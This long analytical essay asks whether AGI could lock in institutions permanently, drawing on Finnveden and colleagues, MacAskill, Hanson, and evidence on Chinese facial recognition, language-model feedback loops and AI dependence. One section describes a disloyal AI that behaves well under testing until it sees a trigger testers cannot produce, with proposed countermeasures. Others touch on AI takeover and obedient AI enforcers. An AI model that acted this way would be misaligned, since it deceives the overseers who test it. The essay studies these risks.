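The first is foreign intervention. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" fell after twelve years because it lost a war, and Spanish invaders and their local allies conquered the Aztec empire after about a century. Foreign countries can also undermine a government by example. The economist Bryan Caplan argues that Soviet party members lost faith in communism partly because people in freer countries were visibly richer and happier. A world government would have no foreign countries to threaten it. Finnveden and colleagues' argument requires only that such a government would be feasible if enough of the world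 wanted it, and they point out that the technology to run one is recent.

Aging and death are another source of instability, because a new leader may have different goals. Caplan considers succession by far the biggest cause of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. But Finnveden and colleagues also cite Anders Sandberg, a researcher at Oxford, who estimated that ending aging would extend the average dictator's rule by only four years.

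In the interview *Oxford's Anders Sandberg on solar flares, the annual risk of nuclear war* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018), Sandberg explains his estimate that dictators would rule for about four more years on average if they did not age. He used data on political leaders to estimate how age affects their chance of losing power, then removed the effect of aging. Dictators already ruled for about 12 years on average, so this is an increase of about a third. The gain is small because few dictators die of natural causes while in power, and most are removed by ambitious people around them. Even with an average reign of 16 years, a dictator would have about a 6 percent chance of losing power each year.

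However, an average can hide a few very long reigns. If 98 dictators out of 100 gained nothing and two gained 200 years each, the average gain would also be four years. Aging seems to matter more for rulers who have already been in power for a long time. A researcher interviewed in Meduza's *A very grim portrait* (2023) reports that after 20 years in office, personalist dictators are more likely to leave power by dying than in any other way. Dictators are also getting older. The political scientist Nyrup finds that their average age has risen from 55 to 65 since 1950, while that of democratic leaders has stayed at around 55.

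Regimes usually survive a dictator's death in office. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz, in *When Dictators Die*, conclude that such a death rarely creates an opportunity for regime change. They examined all 79 dictators who died in office between 1946 and 2012, and *When dictators die, stability reigns* (2016) reports that the regime was still intact through the following year in 87 percent of cases. Dictators who stay in office to the end probably have unusually loyal followers, so this does not show that death is harmless to regimes in general.

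These findings are compatible with Caplan's view, because a regime can survive its leader and still abandon the leader's goals. Communist parties kept ruling the Soviet Union after Stalin and China after Mao, but their policies changed greatly. If the goals are what matters, ending death could have a larger effect than Sandberg's four years suggest. Finnveden and colleagues' argument does not depend on longer human lives, since AI systems do not age and can be copied to many places.

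The third source of instability is new technology that favors new values. Farming brought people together in larger groups and probably made them more willing to accept hierarchy, and the printing press helped Protestantism spread. These changes would stop if people ever invented all the major technologies. Finnveden and colleagues think such changes could stop mattering earlier, because no invention is likely to give a powerless group enough advantage to defeat an institution with an unlimited supply of loyal AI workers.

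The last source is internal rebellion. In some cases, soldiers or officials turn against a government or decline to defend it. In others, rebels are strong enough to defeat its supporters. If AI systems replaced the soldiers and officials, no insiders would be left to rebel, and a large enough power advantage for the government would make other rebellions hopeless. This may be the most important of the four changes. Sandberg found that most dictators lose power to the people around them, and his estimate for a world without aging assumes those people are still there.

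### Persistent path-dependence

The philosopher William MacAskill takes up the argument in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), which responds to the view that the effects of present actions, apart from human extinction, will fade and make no predictable difference to the distant future.

Finnveden and colleagues define lock-in as an event after which far fewer long-run outcomes remain likely for some feature of society. MacAskill considers this the best definition available but finds the word "lock-in" misleading. It suggests a state that nobody can leave, whereas the people in charge may be able to change society but never want to. A society can also keep changing after an event that has greatly narrowed its likely long-run outcomes.

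MacAskill therefore prefers "persistent path-dependence". An event has this property if it could easily have gone differently, its effects last for a substantial part of civilization's lifetime, and those effects predictably change how good the future is likely to be. The first condition is closer to contingency than to Pierson's path dependence, in which each step makes the next more likely. A later post, *Here Are The Pathways*, accepts that MacAskill's term may be more precise but keeps "lock-in" because it is shorter.

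MacAskill describes several ways in which people could gain more control over the future. They could have an AI system enforce a constitution, and regularly restart the original version to check that its successors still follow the constitution, much as if Americans could ask James Madison what theirs meant. Rulers could also live indefinitely, as humans or as digital copies. MacAskill imagines Stalin filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. People might choose the preferences of the next generation, most of whom would probably be AI systems. They might also fix their own preferences, as a believer would by making himself unable to doubt his faith.

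Other developments would reduce disruption. Technological progress would slow as fewer discoveries remained, and better forecasting would help rulers avoid mistakes. Power might become concentrated in one country or one person, which would remove outside competition. Or defense might become much easier than attack. MacAskill thinks this is more likely than not for star systems, because an attacker would have to cross enormous distances in full view of the defender. Whoever settled a star system first might keep it indefinitely.

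Some of these mechanisms would remove the need for a single dominant institution. Two rival powers could agree to a treaty and build their armed forces out of AI systems that enforce it. A ruler would not need to watch subjects who were designed to be content. But AI-enforced constitutions, AI-enforced treaties and designed populations all require people to set a mind's goals reliably and keep them from changing. If that proves impossible, all three mechanisms fail, so having several of them supports the argument less than it seems to.

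A comment on MacAskill's summary of the essay, *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go*, offers a simpler argument. Technological, economic and demographic changes cause much of the change in values and institutions. Those changes will slow greatly after a period of explosive growth, so values and institutions will change more slowly too. This is plausible, but slower change is much less than permanence. Institutions can also undermine themselves without any new technology, as medieval Genoa's did.

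MacAskill goes further than Finnveden and colleagues by saying that such effects are fairly likely this century, partly because AI could bring many of these technologies within a few years of one another. Rulers facing so much upheaval would want to secure their power in the short term, and could then use the same tools to keep it.

### Lock-in escape velocity

Rulers may not need to make their power permanent all at once. MacAskill imagines the leaders of a world government who can very probably stay in power for 10 years. During that time, they find ways to secure their power for another 20 years, and during those 20, for another 40. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity", by analogy with the idea that people could live indefinitely once medicine extended their lives faster than they aged. Finnveden and colleagues made a similar point, adding that the founders would not have to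 decide at the start exactly what to preserve.

If each period is twice as long as the one before, 17 periods add up to about 1.3 million years. Whether the leaders are likely to last that long depends on what "very probably" means and on whether their chance of failure keeps falling.

| Chance of failure in each period | Chance of lasting 1.3 million years (17 periods) | 1.3 billion years (27 periods) | 1.4 trillion years (37 periods) |
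|---|---|---|---|
| 10% every time | 17% | 6% | 2% |
| 1% every time | 84% | 76% | 69% |
| 10% at first, then halving each time | 81% | 81% | 81% |

If the leaders have a 10 percent chance of failure in every period, they will probably lose power long before a million years have passed, even though their yearly risk falls from about 1 percent in the first decade to about 1 in 6 million in the seventeenth period. If the chance of failure instead halves each period (10 percent, 5 percent, 2.5 percent and so on), the risks never add up to more than 20 percent, and the chance of survival levels off near 81 percent.

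A footnote to the essay, which is part of the *Better Futures* series, gives the general condition. For an institution to have any chance of lasting forever, its total risk over all future time must be finite, so its hazard rate must eventually fall faster than in inverse proportion to its age. Making each secure period twice as long as the last is not enough if the chance of failure per period stays the same. A constant 1 percent chance per period would give the institution a good chance of lasting a million years, but no chance of lasting forever. MacAskill's example shows how permanence could come about, but it assumes the decline in risk on which the conclusion depends.

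There are reasons to expect the risk to decline somewhat. Leaders could use each period to disarm opponents, improve their AI systems and spread copies of them more widely. But for the leaders to last, every serious danger has to decline. If they removed every risk except one, and that one stayed at 1 in 100,000 a year, their chance of lasting a million years would be only about 1 in 22,000. The remaining danger could be a flaw in the AI systems that nobody had thought to look for.

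In the case where risk halves each time, more than half of all failures happen in the first ten years. If the process works as MacAskill describes, opponents would have their best chance of stopping it early, when the leaders' hold on power might still look temporary. He therefore warns that the point of no return could come well before anyone has the technology for permanent control.

The same process might be used to keep options open. Forethought's *Bootstrapping to Viatopia* proposes that the country leading in AI pause development for one month so its leaders can decide whether they need longer. A month is easier to agree on than several decades, and each extension could draw on what people had learned. The proposal has a similar weakness, since leaders under pressure from competitors might become less willing to extend the pause each time.

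### Whether AI systems could be reliable enough

A million-year institution needs AI systems that avoid a fatal failure for a million years, and nobody can test them for that long. Testers could run a million copies for one year, but this would not show how the systems behave in circumstances that arise only after centuries of change.

Finnveden and colleagues discuss a related problem, that a disloyal system could behave well until it saw something testers could not produce, such as the factors of a number too large for them to factor. They suggest supervising the system closely whenever it receives a new kind of input, and examining its internal computations for signs of such a plan. They also argue that testers at least as capable as the system would notice any clue it could use to recognize a test. It is harder for testers to keep up if the institution keeps building more capable systems,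 so they suggest improving the systems in small steps or no longer improving them.

Copies of one system may also fail together. A majority vote among 101 copies would almost never be wrong if each copy had an independent 10 percent chance of misjudging a question, but it would be useless if one persuasive argument misled them all. Finnveden and colleagues recognize that voting removes only random drift. They rely on two other safeguards against arguments that mislead every copy: using supervisors who have not heard the argument and keeping the systems from encountering it.

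It may also be unclear what counts as drift. Suppose the goal is to preserve democracy, and people later become able to make thousands of digital copies of themselves. An AI system that gives each copy a vote might be applying the founders' principle or betraying it. The institution could ask the stored minds of the founders, but their answer might depend on how someone explained the situation to them. Finnveden and colleagues would treat this as a warning sign and have the institution choose a cautious option. This could prevent disaster, but the institution would then be following a rule of caution instead of its original goal.

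They also acknowledge that careful philosophical reflection might lead every institution to similar values. If so, only institutions that refused to reflect could preserve a wide variety of goals.

Their most general reply is that if alignment fails, misaligned AI systems are more likely to end up ruling the world than ordinary politics is to continue. This may be a good reason to worry about AI, but it does not support the premise. An AI takeover would mean that people had lost control of the future, but not necessarily that the AI systems' own goals and institutions were stable.

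### Rivals that keep adapting

Readers on the forum LessWrong objected to MacAskill's summary on different grounds. One commenter on *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go* argued that being able to redesign minds would speed up evolution. The commenter expected some groups to fix their values permanently, but wrote that "they will lose to those who keep the ability to change". Another doubted that people who could transform themselves would choose stability, and thought that settlers around distant stars would grow apart because messages would take years to arrive.

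Finnveden and colleagues suggest three replies. First, a group can keep its goals fixed while changing its methods, and a capable AI system may be equally good at gathering resources or winning wars whatever its ultimate goals. If so, fixed goals would not put a group at a disadvantage. Second, settlers could carry exact copies of the same values, along with rules for resolving any differences when they met again. Third, a dominant institution could prevent rivals from arising.

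The last reply applies only once the institution is dominant. Until then, any precaution that slows learning could help a rival. The most reliable protections against drift, such as frequent resets and a halt to new technology, would also do the most to stop an institution from adapting. An institution without rivals can adopt them without being overtaken, so the second premise is much easier to defend if the third already holds. If several powers are competing, permanence would require either loyal systems that learn as fast as any others or a lasting advantage for defense.

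### Hanson's criticism of value lock-in

The economist Robin Hanson wrote *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022) in response to MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*. He mainly disputes the inference that if AI systems never die, their values will never change. Firms, cities and nations can last indefinitely, yet their values often change greatly. Software does not age either, but people keep changing it, and it "consistently rots".

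Hanson also denies that immortality would help anyone take over the world, since many immortal beings could compete with one another. Hanson thinks only one scenario in the book could plausibly produce a permanent ruler, and considers it unlikely. In that scenario, a single AI system quickly becomes far more capable than all of humanity combined.

*AGI and Lock-in* answers part of this criticism. Finnveden and colleagues propose resets, supervision and testing to keep values stable, rather than inferring stability from immortality alone. Nations change partly because new people keep replacing the old ones, and the proposed institution would not depend on new people. Existing powers could also create the institution by agreement, so the argument does not require a sudden takeover by one AI system. But Hanson's examples are still relevant to how likely permanence is, because every long-lived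 organization so far has changed its values, and nobody has yet shown that the proposed safeguards would work for even a century.

Others who take lock-in seriously have also acknowledged gaps in the case for it. Holden Karnofsky argued that this could be the most important century in history, but in *Weak point in most important century* (2021) he called lock-in a weak point in that argument and described an earlier treatment of it as "pretty hand-wavy".

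Hanson also worries that attempts to prevent lock-in could cause it. *What We Owe the Future* recommends a long period of reflection before humanity makes irreversible choices, and suggests limits on how far one country can dominate the others. Hanson replies that any central power strong enough to enforce such limits could itself freeze values, probably sooner than competition would. MacAskill's later proposals in *Better Futures* partly address this danger. They include making new institutions of global government explicitly temporary and preventing any single country, even a democratic one, from becoming dominant. But an expiry date helps only if the institution's leaders cannot extend it, and leaders may use a short period in power to secure a longer one, according to MacAskill's own account of escape velocity.

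## What has been observed of AI and institutional entrenchment so far

Nobody has built an institution run by AGI, so nobody can observe how long one would last. But researchers have begun to study whether the AI already in use helps rulers keep control, narrows what people believe, or leaves organizations unable to manage without it. Their data cover little more than a decade and can show persistence (that something lasted through the period) and occasionally self-reinforcement.

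### Facial recognition and unrest in China

The most detailed evidence comes from Chinese local governments. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) tested whether AI and autocracy strengthen each other. They combined news reports of 9,267 episodes of local unrest between 2014 and 2020 with records of nearly 3 million government contracts. Public security agencies bought from facial-recognition firms in 28,023 of these contracts. Only about a quarter of the episodes were protests, and the rest were public demands or threats, such as a threat to boycott.

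When unrest in a prefecture (an administrative area below the province) was one standard deviation higher, security agencies' purchases of facial recognition were about 0.2 standard deviations higher in the next quarter. A fast-growing city might have both more unrest and more money for technology, so Beraja and colleagues also looked only at unrest that they could predict from the weather. When there is unrest elsewhere in China, thunder or heavy rain can affect whether there is any locally, but it has little to do with police plans to buy software. With this method, the estimated effect on purchases was larger, at 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations.

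The study tested whether facial recognition curbed unrest by measuring how strongly unrest responded to weather that usually encourages it. Simply comparing places with more and less of the technology would have been misleading, because places that expect trouble buy more. Where security agencies had already bought one standard deviation more facial recognition, the response was about a quarter weaker. Where they had also bought many cameras, it was weaker by at least half. AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, made no clear difference.

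This estimate is imprecise, and only two of its four versions are significant at the 5 percent level. It also measures how unrest responds to a trigger, rather than the overall level of unrest. In average weather, places with one standard deviation more facial recognition had slightly less unrest, a difference of under 0.01 standard deviations, although the real reduction may be larger if places with more unrest buy more of the technology.

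The suppliers benefited too. In the two years after a firm won its first security contract in a place with recent unrest, it produced about ten more software products than it otherwise would have, around five of them for commercial customers. Such firms were also 3 to 4 percentage points more likely to start exporting than firms whose first contract came from another kind of agency in a place with similar unrest, though the data contain only 176 export deals. Since Beraja and colleagues studied only facial recognition, they can't tell whether this work drew talent and money away from other kinds of innovation.

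These results come closer than any other evidence on AI and entrenchment to showing self-reinforcement. Unrest leads to purchases, purchases help suppliers write more software, and better software should make the next purchase more effective. But Beraja and colleagues did not test whether the new software controlled unrest better than the old. Part of the process also works against this cycle, because if purchases reduce unrest, they remove a reason to buy more. The cycle therefore depends heavily on suppliers continuing to improve their software.

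The study doesn't measure whether the technology helps the regime survive. Before the first of these contracts, the Communist Party had governed China for more than sixty years without facial recognition. Reducing local unrest may also do little to protect a leader from rivals within the party. Beraja and colleagues say they do not believe AI is the main source of China's political stability. They add that the cycle is not inevitable, since firms may innovate less if they fear the state will seize their property.

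*Limited Deterrence, Strong Preemption*, a conference paper from August 2026, supports parts of this account. It uses 8.2 million street-view images to map surveillance cameras in China and compares the map with the locations of 136,330 protests. It reports that cities with more facial recognition had fewer protests, especially where cameras were dense, but that camera density alone made no reliable difference. Beraja and colleagues had also found that cameras alone did not reduce unrest. In the 2026 paper, cameras did seem to suppress protests within 200 meters, though some of those protests may have moved a few streets away.

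Surveillance in China still needs many people. *Under Watchful Eyes* (Guo 2024) describes neighborhood agents who visit people the government considers a threat, keep records of their patrols and try to settle complaints. Guo found that complaints were less likely to grow into unrest where there were more agents, while more cameras had no such effect.

Governments have had trouble checking whether these agents do their work. The Population Studies and Training Center's *Preventing Collective Action Through Digital Surveillance* (2026) describes research by the sociologist Han Zhang, who used 51,611 government contracts to study how Chinese cities monitor them. Some agents must carry phones that track their movements, and must upload photographs to prove that they are on patrol. Zhang found that protests declined in cities that introduced such monitoring. In Mahoney and Thelen's theory, people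 who apply rules can use their discretion to gradually change them, and this monitoring reduces that discretion. Zhang's findings are about how well surveillance works, so they don't show self-reinforcement or persistence.

Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2025), in *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, identified 1,636 deals for surveillance technology between 2008 and 2021, of which Chinese exporters made 250 and American exporters 215. Autocracies and weak democracies were more likely to buy from China in years of unrest, and their political institutions tended to deteriorate at about the same time. Mature democracies did not follow this pattern. A government that had already decided to tighten its control might buy surveillance technology and weaken the courts in the same year, so the purchases may be a symptom of the decline rather than a cause. The study shows that the technology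 spreads to governments under pressure, but it does not show that the resulting institutions reinforce themselves or persist.

### Feedback between language models and their users

Institutions also depend on what people believe, and *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) suggests that language models could entrench beliefs. A model learns from what people write, repeats it to them, and then learns from what they write next. In the paper, "lock-in" means that one set of beliefs becomes and stays dominant while the alternatives fade.

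In one mathematical model, a single AI system and a group of users all try to estimate the same quantity. Each user takes imperfect measurements and tells the AI their current estimate. The AI combines these estimates and reports the result to everyone. Users treat the report as independent evidence, although it already contains their own estimates, so they count the same measurements again and again.

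The outcome depends on the product of the number of users, the weight the AI gives each user's belief, and the weight each user gives the AI's belief. Everyone eventually reaches the truth if this product is 1 or less, but becomes confident in a false answer if it is more than 1. With 100 users, false confidence results when both weights exceed 0.1, even slightly.

Each round trip through the AI multiplies the weight of existing beliefs by this product. If the product is 1.1, that weight is almost 11 times as large after 25 round trips. New measurements keep arriving at the same rate, so errors in the earliest measurements dominate, much as early draws do in a Polya urn. If the product is 0.9, about 7 percent of the weight remains after 25 trips.

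This is self-reinforcement in Pierson's sense, but it follows from the assumption that users never notice the double counting. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that people usually give each opinion less weight as a group grows. They also note that fact-checking would work against lock-in, as would AI abilities that don't come from users.

They then simulated the process with 100 imaginary people. A small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano, played all of them and the authority they consulted. The topics were four contested opinions from Reddit, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. On every topic, the imaginary people began with varied views and converged near one end of the scale. However, the researchers had told them to consult the authority and how much to trust it, and had given them no new outside evidence. Because one model played every part, the result may depend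 more on that model's tendencies than on how people change their minds.

Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence about real users in WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT models over about a year. They extracted the concepts in users' messages and measured their diversity by how closely related two randomly chosen concepts tended to be. The main analysis covered concepts about morality, politics and religion. If talking to a model narrows people's ideas, the diversity of these concepts should fall over time. It fell in conversations with GPT-4 but rose in conversations with the older GPT-3.5-turbo.

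A second test gave stronger results. If feedback through training is narrowing users' ideas, the trend in diversity should turn downward when a version trained on newer human data replaces the old one. On the main measure, it did so at all three replacements in the data. Qiu and colleagues also followed the most active 1 percent of users individually. In that analysis, all six measures pointed to a loss of diversity after new versions arrived, but only two of the results were statistically significant.

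Qiu and colleagues are not certain why diversity dropped. A new version of the chatbot might be better at certain tasks and so attract different requests, even if it had learned nothing from earlier users. People's messages to a chatbot also don't reliably show what they believe, since someone may ask for a speech defending a view they reject. The data are consistent with a feedback loop but don't establish one, and a year is too short to show that any narrowing of beliefs persists.

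### Dependence on AI

An arrangement can also last because people have forgotten how to do without it. *AI Lock-In Is in Progress, and We Must Be Prepared*, a position paper by Kim, Lee and colleagues for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, argues that this is happening with AI. They say excessive reliance erodes people's skills and leaves them less able to function independently, which makes society vulnerable if AI systems fail or are compromised.

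Kim and colleagues claim that dependence on AI is already emerging among individuals, across society and at the national level. Their other main claims are predictions. They use detailed scenarios to trace how the loss of individual skills could lead to failures of national infrastructure, and they warn that interruptions to AI services or conflicts between countries could greatly increase the harm.

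More evidence comes from older technologies. *When Autonomy Breaks* (2025) cites Kunst's study of the falling demand for skilled production workers, which used wage and employment data from more than 160 countries. In that case, technology eliminated jobs and the skills then disappeared. This supports the claim that new technology can cause people to lose skills, but not that losing them makes people rely on the technology more. *Brainrot* (2026) argues that AI developers and leading research conferences have paid too little attention to the loss of skills, which may be one reason there is so little direct evidence.

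Dependence on AI could be self-reinforcing if going back keeps getting harder. Suppose a public agency has 100 employees who can do its work without AI, trains no others, and loses 7 percent of them each year. About 48 would remain after ten years and about 11 after thirty. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) points out that an organization in this position might still have the legal right and physical access needed to switch off its AI systems, but no workable alternative to them. Backup systems, retained expertise and rehearsed procedures would make it easier to stop using AI.

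The self-reinforcement this argument relies on has not yet been demonstrated. Researchers could test for it by measuring how long organizations take to resume work without AI, then measuring again some years later. Even if the switch back did take longer the second time, this would protect the use of AI rather than any particular government, since a new government could take over the same systems.

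### American AI legislation in late 2026

Some writers believe that AI policy is at a critical juncture, in Capoccia and Kelemen's sense of a period when constraints on powerful people relax. Some constraints on American policy loosened in 2026. Trump administration officials had spent months dismissing concerns about AI and national security, and had mainly tried to override state safety laws. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock 2026) describes a marked change after April, when the AI company Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented cyber capabilities.

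Proposals in Congress also changed. The draft Great American AI Act included a three-year ban on state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The original FRONTIER Act would have set uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (July 2026).

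As of December 4, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counted three serious proposals for regulating the most advanced AI: a revised FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. The MONITOR Act would also require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model.

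None of the three had become law by then, and other constraints had hardly changed. In September, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor. The same week, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) described President Trump as still opposed to regulation. Lawmakers were willing to consider more options than before, but it was much less clear that they could enact any of them.

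The administration has also changed policy without Congress. Hashim and colleagues write that the MONITOR Act would in effect formalize the administration's current approach to releasing advanced models. A White House task force has given the developers of these models until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors. A later administration could probably drop these changes more easily than repeal a law.

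An earlier opening in AI policy closed without a comparable federal law. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, describes a time when OpenAI openly supported licensing powerful models and governments gathered for an AI safety summit. The US government later turned against regulation and opposed states that attempted it. An observer in 2023 could have correctly reported that licensing was under serious discussion, but could not have known the outcome.

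The bills of 2026 are also evidence of which options people considered before the outcome was known, but not of whether any of those options would have lasted. They do not yet show self-reinforcement or persistence, because Congress has not created the institution they propose. If it does, evidence of self-reinforcement could come only later, for example if auditors and developers that had adapted to the law began to defend it against repeal.

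## How the AI argument compares with the historical accounts

A decade of data can't settle whether AI would change how institutions persist, but comparing the argument for permanence with the historical accounts can show where they disagree. The comparison depends largely on what would count as a break in persistence, and writers on AI have at least three different ideas of that.

### Three meanings of a break

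AI might only strengthen the mechanisms that already keep institutions going. A government that uses AI to watch its opponents more closely may last longer, but it would last for the same reasons earlier governments did, and the same kinds of events could still bring it down.

A larger change would come if institutions no longer needed people to run them. Courts, armies and tax offices keep going because people come to work each day and apply the rules. If AI systems did all of this work, an institution could continue even if nobody alive supported it.

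In the most extreme case, there would be no more critical junctures. Whatever arrangement emerged from the last one would then remain, or change only within limits that nobody could remove.

Each of these changes could happen without the others. An institution run by machines could still lose a war. Critical junctures could also stop occurring in a society governed entirely by people, if parents could choose their children's beliefs and always passed on their own.

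In China, facial recognition seems to dampen local unrest, but this is evidence only that AI can strengthen the mechanisms that help institutions persist. *AGI and Lock-in*, by Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, goes much further. Its premises about storing goals and keeping AI systems loyal imply that an institution could be reproduced without people. If its premise about a dominant institution also held, there would be no later critical junctures, or at least none that threatened the institution.

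In *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill sees no sharp boundary between lock-in and other path dependence, because nobody can say exactly how much uncertainty about the future has to disappear before something counts as lock-in. This is reasonable as a description of outcomes, but different processes can produce similar outcomes. For example, scribes and computers can both preserve a text for centuries. Errors build up as scribes copy from one another, whereas a computer can compare several copies and correct the errors.

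### What is ordinary about the argument

Historical institutionalists would find much of the argument familiar. MacAskill expects AGI to bring many new technologies within years or decades, so a very open future could quickly become a fairly settled one. Such a period is a critical juncture in the usual sense. Leaders who use ten secure years to obtain twenty more also fit Pierson's description of using authority to gain more authority.

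The likely motives are ordinary too. Finnveden and colleagues point out that AGI could speed up research and politics so much that people would live through great turmoil in a single year. Leaders who wanted only to stay safe and in office for the rest of their natural lives might therefore need unusually stable institutions. Much of the work, such as setting up a system to vet important AI systems, would be about the same however long the institutions were meant to last, so making them last ten or a hundred times longer might take little extra effort. This resembles the set-up costs in Arthur's account of increasing returns.

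Capoccia and Kelemen's temporal leverage, the length of a legacy divided by the length of the juncture that produced it, also puts the AI case on the same scale as the others. A 10-year juncture has a leverage of 5 if its legacy lasts 50 years and 100,000 if it lasts a million years. Their full formula shrinks this gap because it uses the logarithm of the leverage. If the juncture raised the chance of the outcome from 10 to 60 percent in both cases, the 50-year legacy would score about 0.53 and the million-year legacy about 3.8. The second legacy is 20,000 times as long but scores only about seven times as high.

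These scores don't show why a legacy lasted. An institution with a constant yearly risk of about 1.4 percent has even odds of lasting 50 years, but its chance of lasting a million years is about 1 in 10⁶⁰⁰⁰. A legacy that long would therefore be strong evidence that the risk had changed, but it would not show whether familiar mechanisms had become extremely strong or something else had replaced them.

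The main disagreement is over how legacies end. Collier and Collier think every legacy must eventually end. Pierson expects change to stay within bounds only as long as the mechanism of reproduction works, and quotes North's remark that path dependence is not "a story of inevitability". Lock-in, as Finnveden and colleagues define it, also allows change within bounds, but the AI argument adds that those bounds might be permanent.

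### Comparing the mechanisms

The table lists Mahoney's four mechanisms of reproduction and three other conditions that affect how long institutions last. The last column gives a judgment on whether AI, if it had the claimed effect, would change each one in degree or in kind.

| Mechanism or condition | How it has kept institutions going | What has undone it | What AI might change | Degree or kind |
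|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utility | Switching costs people more than it gains them | Switching becomes cheaper, or alternatives improve | Dependence on AI makes switching harder, while fast retraining makes it easier | Degree, in either direction |
| Function | The wider system needs the institution | The need disappears | States need less tax, labor and military service from citizens | Degree, unless the need disappears entirely |
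| Power | A strong group defends what benefits it | The group splits or its opponents grow stronger | Rulers can more easily watch and defeat opponents | Degree |
| Legitimacy | People believe the institution is right | Their beliefs change | Rulers persuade people better, or design minds that agree with them | Degree for persuasion, kind for designed minds |
| Enforcement by people | Officials, judges and soldiers apply the rules | They reinterpret or neglect the rules, or refuse orders | Loyal AI systems do the work | Kind |
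| Succession | Each generation chooses and trains the next | Successors have different goals | Rulers live longer, or copies of one mind replace successors | Degree for longer lives, kind for copies |
| Outside competition | A common enemy gives members a reason to unite | Foreign powers invade, or life abroad looks better | Defense becomes easier, or one power dominates the world | Degree for defense, kind if no rivals remain |

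#### Utility and function

AI could make some institutions easier to replace. People keep familiar rules partly because learning new ones is slow and expensive. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) observe that people can copy an AI system for the price of the computing power and retrain it much faster than a human worker. If AI lawyers and officials could learn a new legal code in an afternoon, an old code would lose one of its main protections. The need to coordinate would still protect it to some extent, since AI systems working together also need common rules.

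Kulveit and colleagues argue that states have served their people's interests largely because they needed their people. Governments that needed skilled workers and motivated soldiers had a reason to build schools and extend political rights. Even autocracies did so, which Kulveit and colleagues consider an important cause of the later transitions to democracy in South Korea and Taiwan. A state that gets most of its revenue from taxing AI companies would have much less reason to invest in its citizens.

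Rentier states, which live on oil or similar income instead of taxes, are a partial precedent. Kulveit and colleagues note that such governments can be less responsive to citizens and can buy the loyalty of elites and the military. But an oil state still needs people to guard the wells and the palace. AI would change the relationship between state and citizens in kind only if it removed the need for soldiers and officials as well as taxpayers.

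Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, argues that AI differs from earlier automation in kind and degree. The Industrial Revolution mechanized physical tasks, and workers moved into jobs that required more thought. AI competes with people in thinking, so workers may have no similar jobs to move into. With capable AI and humanoid robots, a country's wealth and military strength would no longer depend on its population, and elites would have an incentive to undo reforms such as public education. Carvalho compares this to the samurai, who lost their social position once conscripted peasants with rifles could defeat them.

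Carvalho presents this as a tail risk, a severe but unlikely outcome, and accepts that AI may instead resemble previous waves of automation. The argument also implies that institutions would at first become less durable. If democracy has lasted because governments need their citizens, removing that need would weaken democracy, and whatever replaced it would need some other mechanism to last.

#### Power and legitimacy

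Better surveillance and weapons would mostly add to an advantage rulers already have. As long as people operate them, rulers remain in danger from their own supporters, who have removed more dictators than popular revolts have.

Legitimacy is different, because AI might make it unnecessary. A ruler with machines for soldiers could ignore public opinion as no past ruler could. MacAskill thinks it more likely that a future dictator's subjects would sincerely approve of the regime because they had been designed to. This would differ in kind from propaganda, which has to persuade each generation again and never persuades everyone, because designed minds would not need persuading.

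The same power could stop beliefs from changing even without a dictator. MacAskill cites the physicist Max Planck's suggestion that science advances as older scientists die and younger ones with better views replace them. If moral progress works similarly, parents and developers could unintentionally end it by giving every new mind their own moral views.

#### Enforcement and succession

The clearest change in kind would be to enforcement. Kulveit and colleagues point out that even totalitarian states need people in their security forces, who can refuse orders or stand aside during a revolt. Even enforcers with no local loyalties, such as the soldiers of Genoa's hired governors, can take bribes or go home, so an AI army that could do neither would be unprecedented.

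Loyal enforcement alone would not stop an institution from changing. For example, the effect of Japan's electoral districts drifted even though officials had no discretion over them. An AI system that applied a rule to the letter would allow the same kind of drift. If the system instead adjusted the rule to preserve the rule's purpose, it would be using discretion, which is how people have converted institutions to new uses.

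Finnveden and colleagues' answer is to keep the discretion but give it to a stored mind that never changes. This would be new, because until now discretion has always passed from one person to another. Reproducing an institution without people would then depend heavily on the argument's least certain premise, that AI systems could keep the same goals while learning about a changing world.

Longer lives for rulers would only delay succession, and Sandberg's estimate for dictators was a modest four years. Copies that pursued the founders' goals indefinitely would be a different kind of change, because founders have never been able to choose successors identical to themselves.

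Automating enforcement without solving succession could make politics less stable. Suppose a president has an army of AI systems that obey whoever holds the office. When the president dies, whoever wins the succession contest gets the army, and no officer can refuse to serve a usurper. The contest would be a critical juncture with an unusually large prize. To avoid this, the AI systems would have to obey a rule about who may hold office, and someone would have to decide how the rule applied to a disputed election.

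#### Outside competition

Pierson thinks competition is usually weak in politics, but he names relations between countries as a partial exception. Finnveden and colleagues give the example of Japan, which had almost completely suppressed guns while it was isolated but rearmed after an American fleet arrived in 1853. Under the AI argument, this competition would end, either because one power came to dominate or because attack became hopeless.

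Castles and trenches gave defenders an advantage for a time, as MacAskill acknowledges, until attackers found ways around them. A lasting advantage would therefore differ from these only in degree, though the difference would be very large. A world without rival powers would be a new kind of situation, but creating one would depend on politics as much as technology.

Removing rivals could also weaken an institution. Like Genoa after the emperor's threat receded, a world government would have no outside enemy to unite its members, and they would have more to gain from seizing control than ever before. Loyal AI systems might prevent a struggle for control, but permanence would then again depend on their reliability.

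### Whether later junctures would end

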